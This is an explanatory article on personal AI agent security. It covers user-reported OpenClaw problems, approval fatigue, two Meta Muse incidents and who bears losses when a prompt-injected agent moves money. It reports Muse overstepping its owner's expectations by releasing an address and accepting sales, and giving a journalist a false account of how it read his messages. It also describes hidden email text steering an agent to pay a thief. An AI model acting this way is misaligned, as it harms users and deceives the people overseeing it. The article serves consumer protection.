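*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines the problems that OpenClaw users report and the advice they give each other. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts written between January and July in 13 Reddit forums. Two AI models both flagged 1,218 posts as possibly about security, and people read these and kept 162. The researchers also read 358 reports labelled as security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept the 180 that described a specific problem.

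The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions for making an agent safer, which the researchers grouped into seven strategies. The last column of this table covers how far someone with a hosted agent could follow the same advice.

| Strategy | Share of suggestions | Example | With a hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | 27% | Give the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes | Yes, within the options the provider offers |
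| Isolate the agent | 17% | Run it in a walled-off part of the computer with read-only files | Mostly the provider's job |
| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a record of what it did | Only as far as the app displays one |
| Check skills and plugins | 12% | Write skills instead of downloading them | Partly, by adding fewer |
| Protect credentials | 10% | Use a separate, limited credential for each service | Mostly the provider's job |
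| Keep a person in control | 10% | Approve each change before the agent makes it | Yes |
| Restrict network access | 10% | Keep the control panel off the public internet | The provider's job |

The study is good evidence of what goes wrong for people who run their own agents and of the advice they share, but it can't show how common the problems are. The 162 posts are about 0.65% of those collected. The share of users who had a security problem may differ, because some people post several times, most never post, and victims who haven't noticed an attack can't report it.

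Akhond and colleagues may also have missed relevant posts. They checked 200 posts that both AI models had rejected and found none about security. But with a sample of that size, up to about 1.5% of the rejected posts, or a few hundred, could still be relevant. They therefore call their counts lower bounds and describe the results as a snapshot of reported concerns.

The shares in the table show how often people recommended each precaution. The researchers didn't test whether the advice works or whether the people who gave it follow it. Fewer people recommended restricting network access than limiting permissions, but restricting network access could prevent more harm.

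Akhond and colleagues conclude that developers should build these protections into the agent, because users keep recommending them to make up for weak safeguards. Repeated recommendations alone are weak support for this, since people give similar advice about most software. The GitHub reports are more persuasive. One described approval requests so hard to see that users struggled to check what the agent was about to do. The developers fixed this by adding a display of pending actions that required explicit approval. Until then, even a careful user could not have reviewed those actions properly.

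### Do people read approval requests?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

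A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To learn whether people are paying attention, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether users would refuse a dangerous command when an agent asked for approval. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text was altered and the command that would actually run was unchanged. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

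The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six that auto mode allowed, so having a tired person check the commands as well would have raised the total only to 943.

The study has some weaknesses. Its results support a change that Anthropic was making to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. People who click quickly get through more requests, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% may have happened because fast clickers made up more of those who reached the fiftieth request, not because people got tired. And a dangerous computer command is harder for most people to recognise than, for example, a payment to a stranger. But real users could do several times better than 13.6% and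 still miss most attacks.

Research on older warnings found a similar problem. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) cites a survey by Sunshine and colleagues in which most of the more than 400 respondents ignored browser warnings about a website's security certificate under a wide range of conditions. Repeated false alarms had in effect taught people to ignore the warnings. Approval requests could easily do the same. Someone who receives 20 a day will see about 7,300 in a year, and perhaps none of them will come from an attacker.

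People seem to pay more attention when there is more to consider. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Many of those rejections may have been about how users wanted the work done, not about safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A personal agent could present one plan for an evening's email instead of asking about each message, provided that the software then prevented the agent from departing from the plan.

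Some users tire of permission requests and turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

### Two surprised Muse users

Matt Robb, the seller whose Muse gave out his address, had made this kind of choice. Robb reviews consumer technology in Toronto, and in late September he let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer for a keyboard and sent the buyer his address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale.

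Early reports, including TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again*, did not mention the "allow always" permission that covered Robb's address. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived.

After Robb's posts spread, Meta executive David Singleton got involved, and the company discussed with Robb what had gone wrong. The permission explains why Muse released the address, but not why it suggested, for another item, that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error without further comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Reading the permission screen more carefully could have kept the address private, but it wouldn't have protected the minimum price.

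After the failed sale, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without asking him. The request was reasonable, but it was only an instruction to the model. The Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email had also relied on an instruction. Changing the agent's permissions is safer than instructing it. Robb went further and disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

In the other case, the columnist says he never gave permission. On 19 September, Muse sent Jason Aten of *Inc.* an article idea based on a private text conversation with his podcast co-host about the new iPhone. When he asked where the idea came from, Muse said it had seen notifications on his Mac. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten then found signs that Muse was copying his messages database and had reached row 187,462.

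Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in". A user has to turn on Full Disk Access, an Apple setting that lets an app read protected files, and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he turned on neither. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that Muse did not appear in his Mac's list of apps with Full Disk Access. Singleton conceded that Muse had given Aten a false explanation of how it got the information.

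A Mac developer's test supports Meta by making it less likely that Muse got round Apple's protection. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own app to read the Messages database, which macOS blocked. When he tried to get in through another program that already had Full Disk Access, a permission request appeared that he thinks Aten would have noticed. The test can't establish what happened on Aten's computer. Aten may have granted access and forgotten, a confusing screen may have misled him, or there may have been a bug. Centrum.cz points out that nobody can choose between such explanations without an independent examination or a repeat of the incident.

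Both cases matter for security, although neither involved an attacker, because a hijacked agent has whatever access its user has granted, knowingly or not. Robb misunderstood a choice he had made. Aten, a technology writer, couldn't find out from the agent or the settings what it could read. He argues that even if he did click something by mistake, Meta should have designed Muse so that the result wouldn't surprise him. Apple may be better able to prevent such surprises because it controls the operating system. On 2 October it announced new Mac controls on agents' access to messages, mail and browsing history.

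### When ignoring advice makes sense

Experts often respond to mistakes like Robb's by telling people to be more careful. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that users who ignore such advice are often making a sensible choice. Following the advice takes up everyone's time every day, while the attack it prevents harms only a few people each year.

His rule is that advice is worth following only if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average:

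cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Here Δp is how much the advice reduces a person's chance of becoming a victim in a year, and H is the harm to each victim. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year. Even advice that prevented every attack would take more time than it saved if users spent one second a day following it.

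Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage then, 33 cents was less than three minutes' pay, so checking web addresses for a minute every day would have cost users far more than phishing did. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so they would have received much of the benefit of users' checking.

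The same calculation works for a personal agent, although nobody knows the real figures. If 1% of users suffer a takeover each year, and each victim loses $1,000 and 20 hours valued at $15 an hour, a takeover costs a victim $1,300 and the average loss is $13 per user per year.

| | Read 20 approval requests a day, for five seconds each | Set a low limit on the agent's payment card |
|---|---|---|
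| Time | About 10 hours a year | 10 minutes, once |
| Cost of that time | About $150 a year | $2.50 |
| Assumed effect | Prevents half of takeovers | Halves the money stolen |
| Average loss avoided | $6.50 a year | $5 a year |

Reading every request costs more than 20 times what it saves. It would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a takeover were above about 23%, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it would prevent fewer than half of takeovers. The card limit pays for itself in six months, but if the bank refunded the stolen money, most of the benefit would go to the bank.

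Herley's argument may not apply to every agent or every user. He believed that users understood the real risks better than experts did, because they had ignored advice for years without much harm. Muse and dots came out only in September 2026, so people have had little chance to learn how dangerous these agents are. Some users also have much more to lose than the average user. Someone with a lot of cryptocurrency, or a journalist with confidential sources, may have good reason to read every request.

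Some harms are hard to measure in hours or dollars, and some fall on people other than the user. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press, in a story published by the Los Angeles Times, that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, even if they never agreed to it. A user who weighs only their own time against their own losses will do too little to protect those messages. Herley accepted that most security advice has some benefit, but he objected that people who give it give no weight to the user's time.

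### Measures worth the effort

By Herley's rule, the best measures take a few minutes to set up and then work without the user's attention. They also shouldn't depend on the user recognising an attack.

Connecting fewer accounts is the most effective of these. An account the agent can't reach is safe from planted instructions, stolen agent tokens, a breach at the provider and the agent's own mistakes. Leaving an account out takes no time, though it makes the agent less useful. CBS News reports that Hed Kovetz, the expert who doesn't trust any agent with his email, advises people to be careful about what they share. Engadget's writer connected only two accounts outside Meta, for restaurant bookings and music, and could still use Muse to track prices and make a recipe book. A main mailbox is the best account to leave out, because it may contain password resets, years of tax documents and copies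 of identity papers.

Users should decide what an agent can access before connecting any accounts, because disconnecting one later doesn't recover the data the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press, in an article published by the Los Angeles Times, that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the entire transaction history within seconds. When a connection is necessary, read-only access is a good starting point.

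Users should set spending limits outside the agent. A separate card with a low limit caps losses from both theft and the agent's mistakes, as long as the card company enforces the limit. People who pay for their own model should also set a spending cap with its developer. In the study by Akhond and colleagues, one OpenClaw user's agent repeated a failed task for six hours while the user slept, using about two million tokens.

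Permanent permission is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, such as sorting mail into folders. "Allow one time" is safer for payments, messages to new people and anything containing an address. Choosing it for everything would again produce so many requests that people stop reading them.

The email account and the agent's own account should both require a second proof of identity, such as an app on the user's phone. Setting this up takes a few minutes and makes a stolen password much less useful, although it won't stop a thief who has copied a token or a session cookie. Any login codes must not go to a mailbox that the agent can read.

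An agent should lose access to an account once it finishes the job that required it. If Robb's agent only needed Marketplace until the keyboard sold, he could disconnect it that day. For longer jobs, users can set a reminder to revoke unused connections at each service every three months. This takes little time, and revoking a connection also cuts off any undetected thief who has copied its token.

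People who run OpenClaw have more to do, but they only have to do most of it once. They can put it on a spare computer, turn on the sandbox and keep the control panel off the public internet. They do have to keep installing updates, though, and someone who doesn't expect to do that would be safer with a hosted agent, even though the provider would then hold the tokens.

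## Who bears the loss when a hijacked agent moves money?

A spending limit reduces what a thief can take, but someone still has to bear the remaining loss. In the United States, federal law usually requires the bank to refund money that a thief takes from a consumer's account. In autumn 2026, several large banks told customers that they would treat anything an agent does with a customer's login as done by the customer. If that position is upheld, a customer whose agent follows a thief's instructions could bear the whole loss.

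### What the banks' terms say

Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online agreement in November, cautioning customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent their login or other access to the account, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. If the login then leaks, Citi also treats anything a stranger does with it as authorised. Citi says it has no duty to investigate, even if the agent acted against the customer's instructions. These terms do not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

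Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms that took effect on 24 November, under which the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer and may block some agents. Realtid's *Bankerna* describes a stricter condition, that customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until they have told the bank. Wells Fargo explains that customers can withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop, but it carries on.

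More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable for AI agents' mistakes* reports that JPMorgan Chase bans outside services from using customers' logins. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, the bank can treat the agent's actions as authorised, including transactions the customer never intended. More dates these terms to 27 October, but National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives 1 January 2027. Bank of America has warned customers that they could be liable, with no reported change to its contract.

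EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* gives the main points for PNC and Citizens. PNC's ban builds on an older rule in its terms for the payment service Zelle. A December 2025 copy of those terms from PNC already prohibited customers from sharing their banking login, with exceptions such as a power of attorney.

| Bank | May an outside agent use the customer's login? | Who answers for what the agent does? | What if the login leaks? |
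|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | The bank says no, though its agreement only cautions against it | The customer | The customer, expressly |
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer | Reports mention no separate clause |
| Bank of America | The bank tells customers never to share a login | The customer who shared it | The warning covers activity "resulting from that access", which could include a leak |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, unless the bank blocks the agent | The customer, until the bank learns that permission has ended | The bank's summary does not mention leaks |
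| PNC | Not for transactions, unless the bank permits it | The customer | Reports mention no separate clause |
| Citizens | Reports mention no ban | The customer who authorised the agent | Reports mention no separate clause |

### Security and deposits

The banks have good security reasons for objecting. An agent that signs in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer. National Law Review points out that it has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. The bank can't give it a lower spending limit or cut it off without also affecting the customer. If the agent can read one-time codes, they no longer show that a person is present.

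In late October, the news site Axios reported that banks had found signs of AI agents in customers' accounts. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), many had signed in with valid logins, but some seemed to have entered without permission. The investor David Sacks replied that most of this activity was customers sharing their logins with agents, which he said might break the banks' rules but was not a cyberattack.

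Critics suspect that banks have another motive for restricting agents, because agents could cost them a lot of money even without any crime. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

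That figure depends on all of those dollars starting to earn 3%, and many customers will never use an agent. But the concern is real, since the banks have raised it with regulators. The restrictions fit both motives, because several banks still let outside services read account data through approved connections and block them only from moving money, which both theft and lost deposits would require. Wells Fargo's terms fit the deposit explanation less well, because an agent the bank doesn't block could still move a customer's savings elsewhere.

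Bank of America says it is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Albu says regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

### What Regulation E protects

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers debit cards and most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer "furnished" another person with the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

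When a thief uses a stolen card or code, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- If they report within two business days of learning of the theft, they lose at most $50.
- If they take longer, they can lose up to $500. The amount above $50 covers only later transfers that the bank can show an earlier report would have prevented.
- If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that lists it, there is no cap on their loss from transfers made after those 60 days, if a report in time would have prevented them.

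Suppose a thief steals a banking password and takes $1,000 that day, then $1,000 more on day 10 and again on day 100. The customer learns of the theft on the first day, and on day 20 the bank sends a statement listing the first two transfers. Reporting the theft to the bank stops the thief from taking more.

| Customer reports | Total stolen | Customer loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two business days | $1,000 | $50 | $950 |
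| On day 15 | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| On day 110 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

On day 110, the customer loses $500 of the first two transfers and all of the third, which happened after the 60-day period ended on day 80.

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who writes their PIN on their debit card has the same protection as one who memorises it. This weakens National Law Review's suggestion that a bank could offer agents an approved connection to help show that sharing a password was unreasonable. For consumer transfers under Regulation E, a bank gains little by proving that the customer was unreasonable, because it has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

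Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers wire transfers that consumers order online. Whether it covers cryptocurrency is also uncertain. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that agents looking for lower prices may pay through newer systems that offer less protection than cards.

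### What a contract can't take away

Citi's agreement makes customers responsible when an agent makes errors or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". That qualification appears only in the sentence covering those cases, not in the one about leaked logins. An earlier Wells Fargo *Online Access Agreement* (2026), from May, makes customers solely responsible for transactions by people they give access to, "unless prohibited by applicable law".

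The missing words probably make little legal difference, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. In a 2021 FAQ, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, applied this rule to a very similar case. It said a bank can't use a contract term to deny Regulation E's protection to customers who shared account information with a third party. Courts don't have to follow this guidance, and the CFPB wrote it before personal agents existed.

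The bar also affects Citi's claim that it need not investigate, because a contract can't remove the bank's duty to do so under Regulation E. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank must investigate, usually within ten business days. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

Even so, someone who reads that they are responsible for a leaked login may see no point in calling the bank, and a late report can turn a $50 loss into a much larger one.

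But the bar on waivers protects only the rights that the Act gives. If the exception covers the agent's transfers because the customer furnished the agent with access, the Act gives the customer no right to a refund, and the bar does not help. A dispute over a hijacked agent is therefore likely to depend on what "furnished" means.

### Did the user furnish access to the thief?

Banks can argue that a hijacked agent is like a relative who misuses a borrowed debit card. If a consumer lends a relative their card to withdraw $50 and the relative takes $500, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable, because the consumer chose to trust the relative and the bank could not have known about the limit. A bank can say that an agent that obeys hidden text has also exceeded its authority, and that the user should bear the loss for the same reasons: the user gave the agent the login, and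 the bank never saw the user's instructions.

The user can answer that the exception covers only a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is hosted, the bank could reply that the user furnished the login to the provider, such as Meta. If OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, there may be no other person who received the login. The user also did not give the login to the criminal who wrote the instruction that caused the payment.

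Treating the agent as only a tool is risky for the user, because a court might then decide that the user made the transfer, as with an automatic bill payment. Only a transfer that someone else initiates can be unauthorised, so the user would have to persuade the court that the criminal initiated it by taking control of the tool.

A hijacked agent resembles both a computer infected with malware and a bookkeeper deceived by a false invoice, and the two comparisons suggest different answers about who bears the loss. If malware on a person's computer sends money to a thief, it would be strange to say that the owner made the payment, even though the computer is theirs. But if a user gives their login to a human bookkeeper, and a false invoice tricks the bookkeeper into paying a thief, the user would probably bear the loss, because the bookkeeper made the payment with access the user provided.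 The agent is especially like the bookkeeper if its job was to pay invoices.

The user has a better case when a criminal steals the login from the agent and uses it directly. The transfer is then made by a person to whom the user never gave access. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud or robbery. To avoid refunding the user, Citi would have to argue that trusting the agent with the login meant giving access to anyone who later obtained it.

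A case involving the same bank supports a narrow meaning of "furnished". In *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981), a man pretending to check whether a cash machine worked watched a customer type his code, then got the customer to let him use his card and withdrew $400. A New York City court ordered Citibank to refund the money because the customer had handed over the card but had not given the man the code. The case is only modest support, since it was decided by a low-level court and did not involve software.

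In its white paper, the Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether giving an agent access triggers the exception, and what happens if an attacker compromises the agent. It doesn't claim that the law favors banks. It also notes that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents when the association began its work in 2025.

Evidence may decide many disputes before anyone reaches these questions. The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised. But a hijacked agent's payment will look normal in the bank's records, and Citi's agreement treats those records as conclusive unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary. With a hosted agent, the customer may have to get that evidence from the provider.

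Court rulings may come slowly. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and waives class actions, in which many customers sue together. The March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) also has an arbitration clause. An arbitrator's decision doesn't bind courts in later cases, and the public may never see it.

### Credit cards and shops

With a credit card, the law limits the user's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the card company has to prove that the use was authorised. The major card networks have voluntarily reduced the limit to zero, subject to conditions. A credit card user can also dispute the charge before paying it, while a debit card user whose account has been emptied may have to wait for a refund before they can pay the rent.

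However, the legal test could also work against someone whose agent was hijacked. Use of a credit card counts as authorised if the person who used it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to think the other person had permission. A bank could argue that saving a card in an agent creates that impression. The Consumer Bankers Association calls it "at best, unclear" whether authorising an agent has this effect.

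Its white paper also cites a 2001 case in which a Connecticut court rejected a cardholder's claim of unauthorised use. He had benefited from the arrangement, receiving $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A user whose agent pays a thief has a stronger position because they gain nothing from the payment. But they do benefit from the agent in general, and a bank might try to extend the comparison to that benefit.

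When a card company refunds a disputed purchase, it can often recover the money from the shop. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, a legal analysis, explains that the shop then has to show that the purchase was authorised, which is hard if it dealt only with software. In response, some businesses have changed their terms or blocked agents. Target treats purchases through agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). National Law Review reports that Amazon blocks the Muse agent, and that Delta and Yelp have also kept agents out.

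Target's terms may help it in a dispute with a customer, but they can't change what the customer's card company owes under federal law. They also may not help Target much if the card network wants stronger proof that the cardholder agreed.

American Express offers more protection than the law requires. In November, Kiplinger described it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Ordinary fraud rules don't cover such purchases, because the agent had permission to buy something. Kiplinger doesn't say which agents or purchases qualify, so a cardholder would need to check the conditions before relying on the protection.

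### The rules in the UK and the EU

UK and EU payment law starts from similar principles. When a thief uses stolen payment credentials, the customer normally loses at most £35 under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, or €50 under the EU's second Payment Services Directive. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and must then prove its case if it disagrees. Customers must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after it was made. As in the United States, a bank can't use its contract to give consumers less protection than these rules do.

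A customer's own conduct matters much more in the UK and EU than under Regulation E. Customers there can lose the whole amount if they intentionally or through gross negligence fail to protect their credentials. A bank could argue that someone who pasted a password into an agent broke its rules on purpose. The customer could reply that they intended to get help with bills, not to expose the account. The outcome may depend on how clear the bank's warning was.

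European rules also protect customers by normally requiring banks to check two independent proofs of identity before a payment, such as a password and an approval on the customer's phone. If the bank didn't require both, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. So if a hijacked agent has only the password, either the payment should fail or the bank should bear the loss. The protection is weaker if the agent can also read the codes that some banks send as the second proof.

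The law lets licensed payment companies start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If one makes an unauthorised payment, the bank has to refund the customer first and can then claim the money from the company if the company was at fault. An agent doesn't count as a licensed payment company just because a customer gave it a password.

The UK also protects people whom criminals trick into sending a payment themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims for domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000. If a hijacked agent puts a thief's account number into a payment and the user approves it in the banking app, the user may have a good claim, because a criminal deceived them. If the agent sent the payment without the user's approval, the bank might argue that the user had authorised the agent and that the criminal had deceived only the software.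 It would be odd if the user got less protection for a payment they never saw, but the rules don't mention agents.

The EU directive has no general equivalent. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on new rules that include refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. A hidden instruction in an invoice wouldn't normally count as impersonating the bank.

### One $3,000 loss in four variants

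Suppose a user in the United States loses $3,000 in one transaction and reports it the next day. The money leaves a checking account in the first three variants, and the user pays by credit card in the last.

| What happened | What the user probably loses | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the banking password and sends himself the money | $50 at most | Settled if the thief took the password from the user. An inference if it leaked from the agent |
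| Hidden text in an email makes the agent pay a thief | $50 at most or the full $3,000 | Unsettled |
| The agent misreads a $300 bill and pays $3,000 | $3,000, less whatever the payee returns | Fairly settled |
| The agent buys the wrong $3,000 laptop through a connection the card company approves | $3,000, unless the shop takes it back or the card company refunds it | Settled for ordinary cards. American Express's protection depends on its terms |

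If a Citi customer's password leaked from the agent, the bank will probably refuse a refund at first, because under its agreement the transfer counts as authorised by the customer. The CFPB's guidance is a good argument against that position. It helps to put the dispute in writing and include any sign that the transfer came from an unfamiliar device.

In the email variant, who bears the loss depends on whether the agent looks more like the infected computer or the deceived bookkeeper. What the user asked it to do could affect that choice. A user who asked the agent only to summarise mail can say that it had no authority to pay anyone. A user who told it to pay every invoice has a weaker case, because the payment resembles the job they gave it.

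The $300 bill is easier because both views of the agent lead to the same result. If the agent is like a relative with a borrowed card, the user is responsible even when it does more than the user allowed. If it is a tool, the user made the payment. The bank didn't cause the error, so the user has to ask the payee for the money back or consider a claim against the agent's provider.

Regulation E's exception ends once the customer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, so a later transfer can count as unauthorised. This partly answers Duffus's question about an agent that won't stop, since the customer only has to notify the bank, not make the agent obey. Wells Fargo can reasonably ask when it received notice, but if it refused a refund only because the customer couldn't prove they had switched the agent off, it would be demanding more than the regulation requires.

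The laptop purchase, made through an approved connection, isn't unauthorised, because the user wanted the agent to buy a laptop. The ordinary right to dispute a faulty or undelivered product doesn't help either, because the shop sent what the agent ordered. American Express's protection is valuable in this situation. Sacks says American Express is an authorised connection in Muse, which lets users limit and withdraw the agent's access. If a criminal had hijacked the agent to buy the laptop for himself, whether the user had authorised the purchase would again be in question, but a connection with its own limits and records would make it easier to show what the user had allowed.

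Most banks don't yet offer agents an approved way to make payments. JPMorgan Chase and Citi allow read-only access through certain outside services, and the broker Charles Schwab is developing connections that would share information with agents but not let them move money. In August, the CFPB sent a proposed revision of its rule on sharing financial data to the White House for review. One open issue is who counts as a consumer's authorised representative, which could determine whether banks have to share data with agents. The part of the law behind the rule does not address who pays when something goes wrong.

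## What does the law require of those who make and supply agents?

A user whose bank refuses a refund can try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Most such companies limit their liability in the terms users accept at sign-up. The law overrides some of those limits, and the terms don't bind outsiders, such as a friend who receives malware from the user's agent.

### What users agree to

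OpenAI added duties for dot owners to its terms on 30 September 2026, the day after the launch. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, owners must give a dot clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what it does, and they are liable for transactions it makes on their behalf.

Monitoring is difficult because dots do some of their work in the background. As with the banks' terms, it is unclear whether a payment caused by a thief's hidden text counts as made on the user's behalf.

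OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have separate terms. They require disputes to go to arbitration and incorporate OpenAI's *Service Terms*, which cover particular features. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the Service Terms that makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". Another clause puts any use of ChatGPT's outputs at the user's "sole risk". Neither clause clearly covers what a hijacked agent does, since the user didn't take the action and a bank transfer is more than an output.

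Anthropic tells users to make sure that they have the authority to give Claude access to another service and that doing so complies with that service's terms. A JPMorgan Chase customer who gave Claude their banking login would therefore be ignoring both companies' terms.

The large providers' general terms also cap what an American user can claim. These were the caps in 2025, before the companies launched their personal agents. A company may since have changed its cap or added terms for its agent.

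| Company | Most it would owe a user |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100, or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months if that is more |
| Anthropic | $100, or what the user paid in the previous six months if that is more |
| Meta | $100, or what the user paid in the previous 12 months if that is more |
| Google | $200, or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months if that is more |

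With caps like these, someone who had paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus for a year could recover at most $240 of a $3,000 loss, and a user of the free version of Muse could recover at most $100.

Some terms also exclude whole kinds of loss. *Even AI Companies Know Their Models Can't Be Trusted*, a blog post from Planet Earth and Beyond, quotes Anthropic's European consumer terms, which forbid commercial use and exclude liability for lost profit or business. A freelancer who used a personal subscription for client work would have trouble claiming compensation for losing a client. The same post quotes Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant, which require users to cover Microsoft's losses from claims related to their use. If a user's friend sued Microsoft over the user's use of Copilot, Microsoft could try to recover its losses from the user.

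Courts don't enforce every such term. California, for example, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm. European consumer law goes further and makes unfair terms unenforceable. The EU's Digital Content Directive also requires consumer services to be as secure as a user can reasonably expect and to receive security updates, even if the user provides personal data instead of paying. If a service falls short, the user can demand a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, but national law determines whether they also get damages.

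### Terms for businesses

Commercial terms are different, and news reports often quote them as if they applied to everyone. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) criticises a major provider for making its business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit customers from giving their access credentials to third parties and require them to report unauthorised access promptly.

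OpenAI's business terms can apply even to someone at home. They cover its API, the connection through which other software uses its models, so a person who runs OpenClaw with an OpenAI key has accepted them. If that person's agent leaks the key, they must tell OpenAI promptly once they find out.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A company can't use its terms to avoid liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

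The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The old 1985 rules left this unclear. In the UK, where the new directive does not apply, it is still unclear whether software alone counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

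OpenAI opened dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week too early for the new rules to apply. But the directive treats substantially modified software as newly placed on the market, so a major update could bring dots under it. OpenAI and an injured user might well disagree about which updates are substantial.

Weak security can make a product defective, and an attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. The maker normally has a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update it issued, or from its failure to issue a security update needed to keep the product safe.

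Prompt injection will be harder to judge than a missing update. A provider could argue that no one is entitled to expect an agent to resist every planted instruction, because no developer can achieve this. The injured person would have a stronger case if they identified a specific missing safeguard, such as a request for approval before the agent sends a file to someone new. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022.

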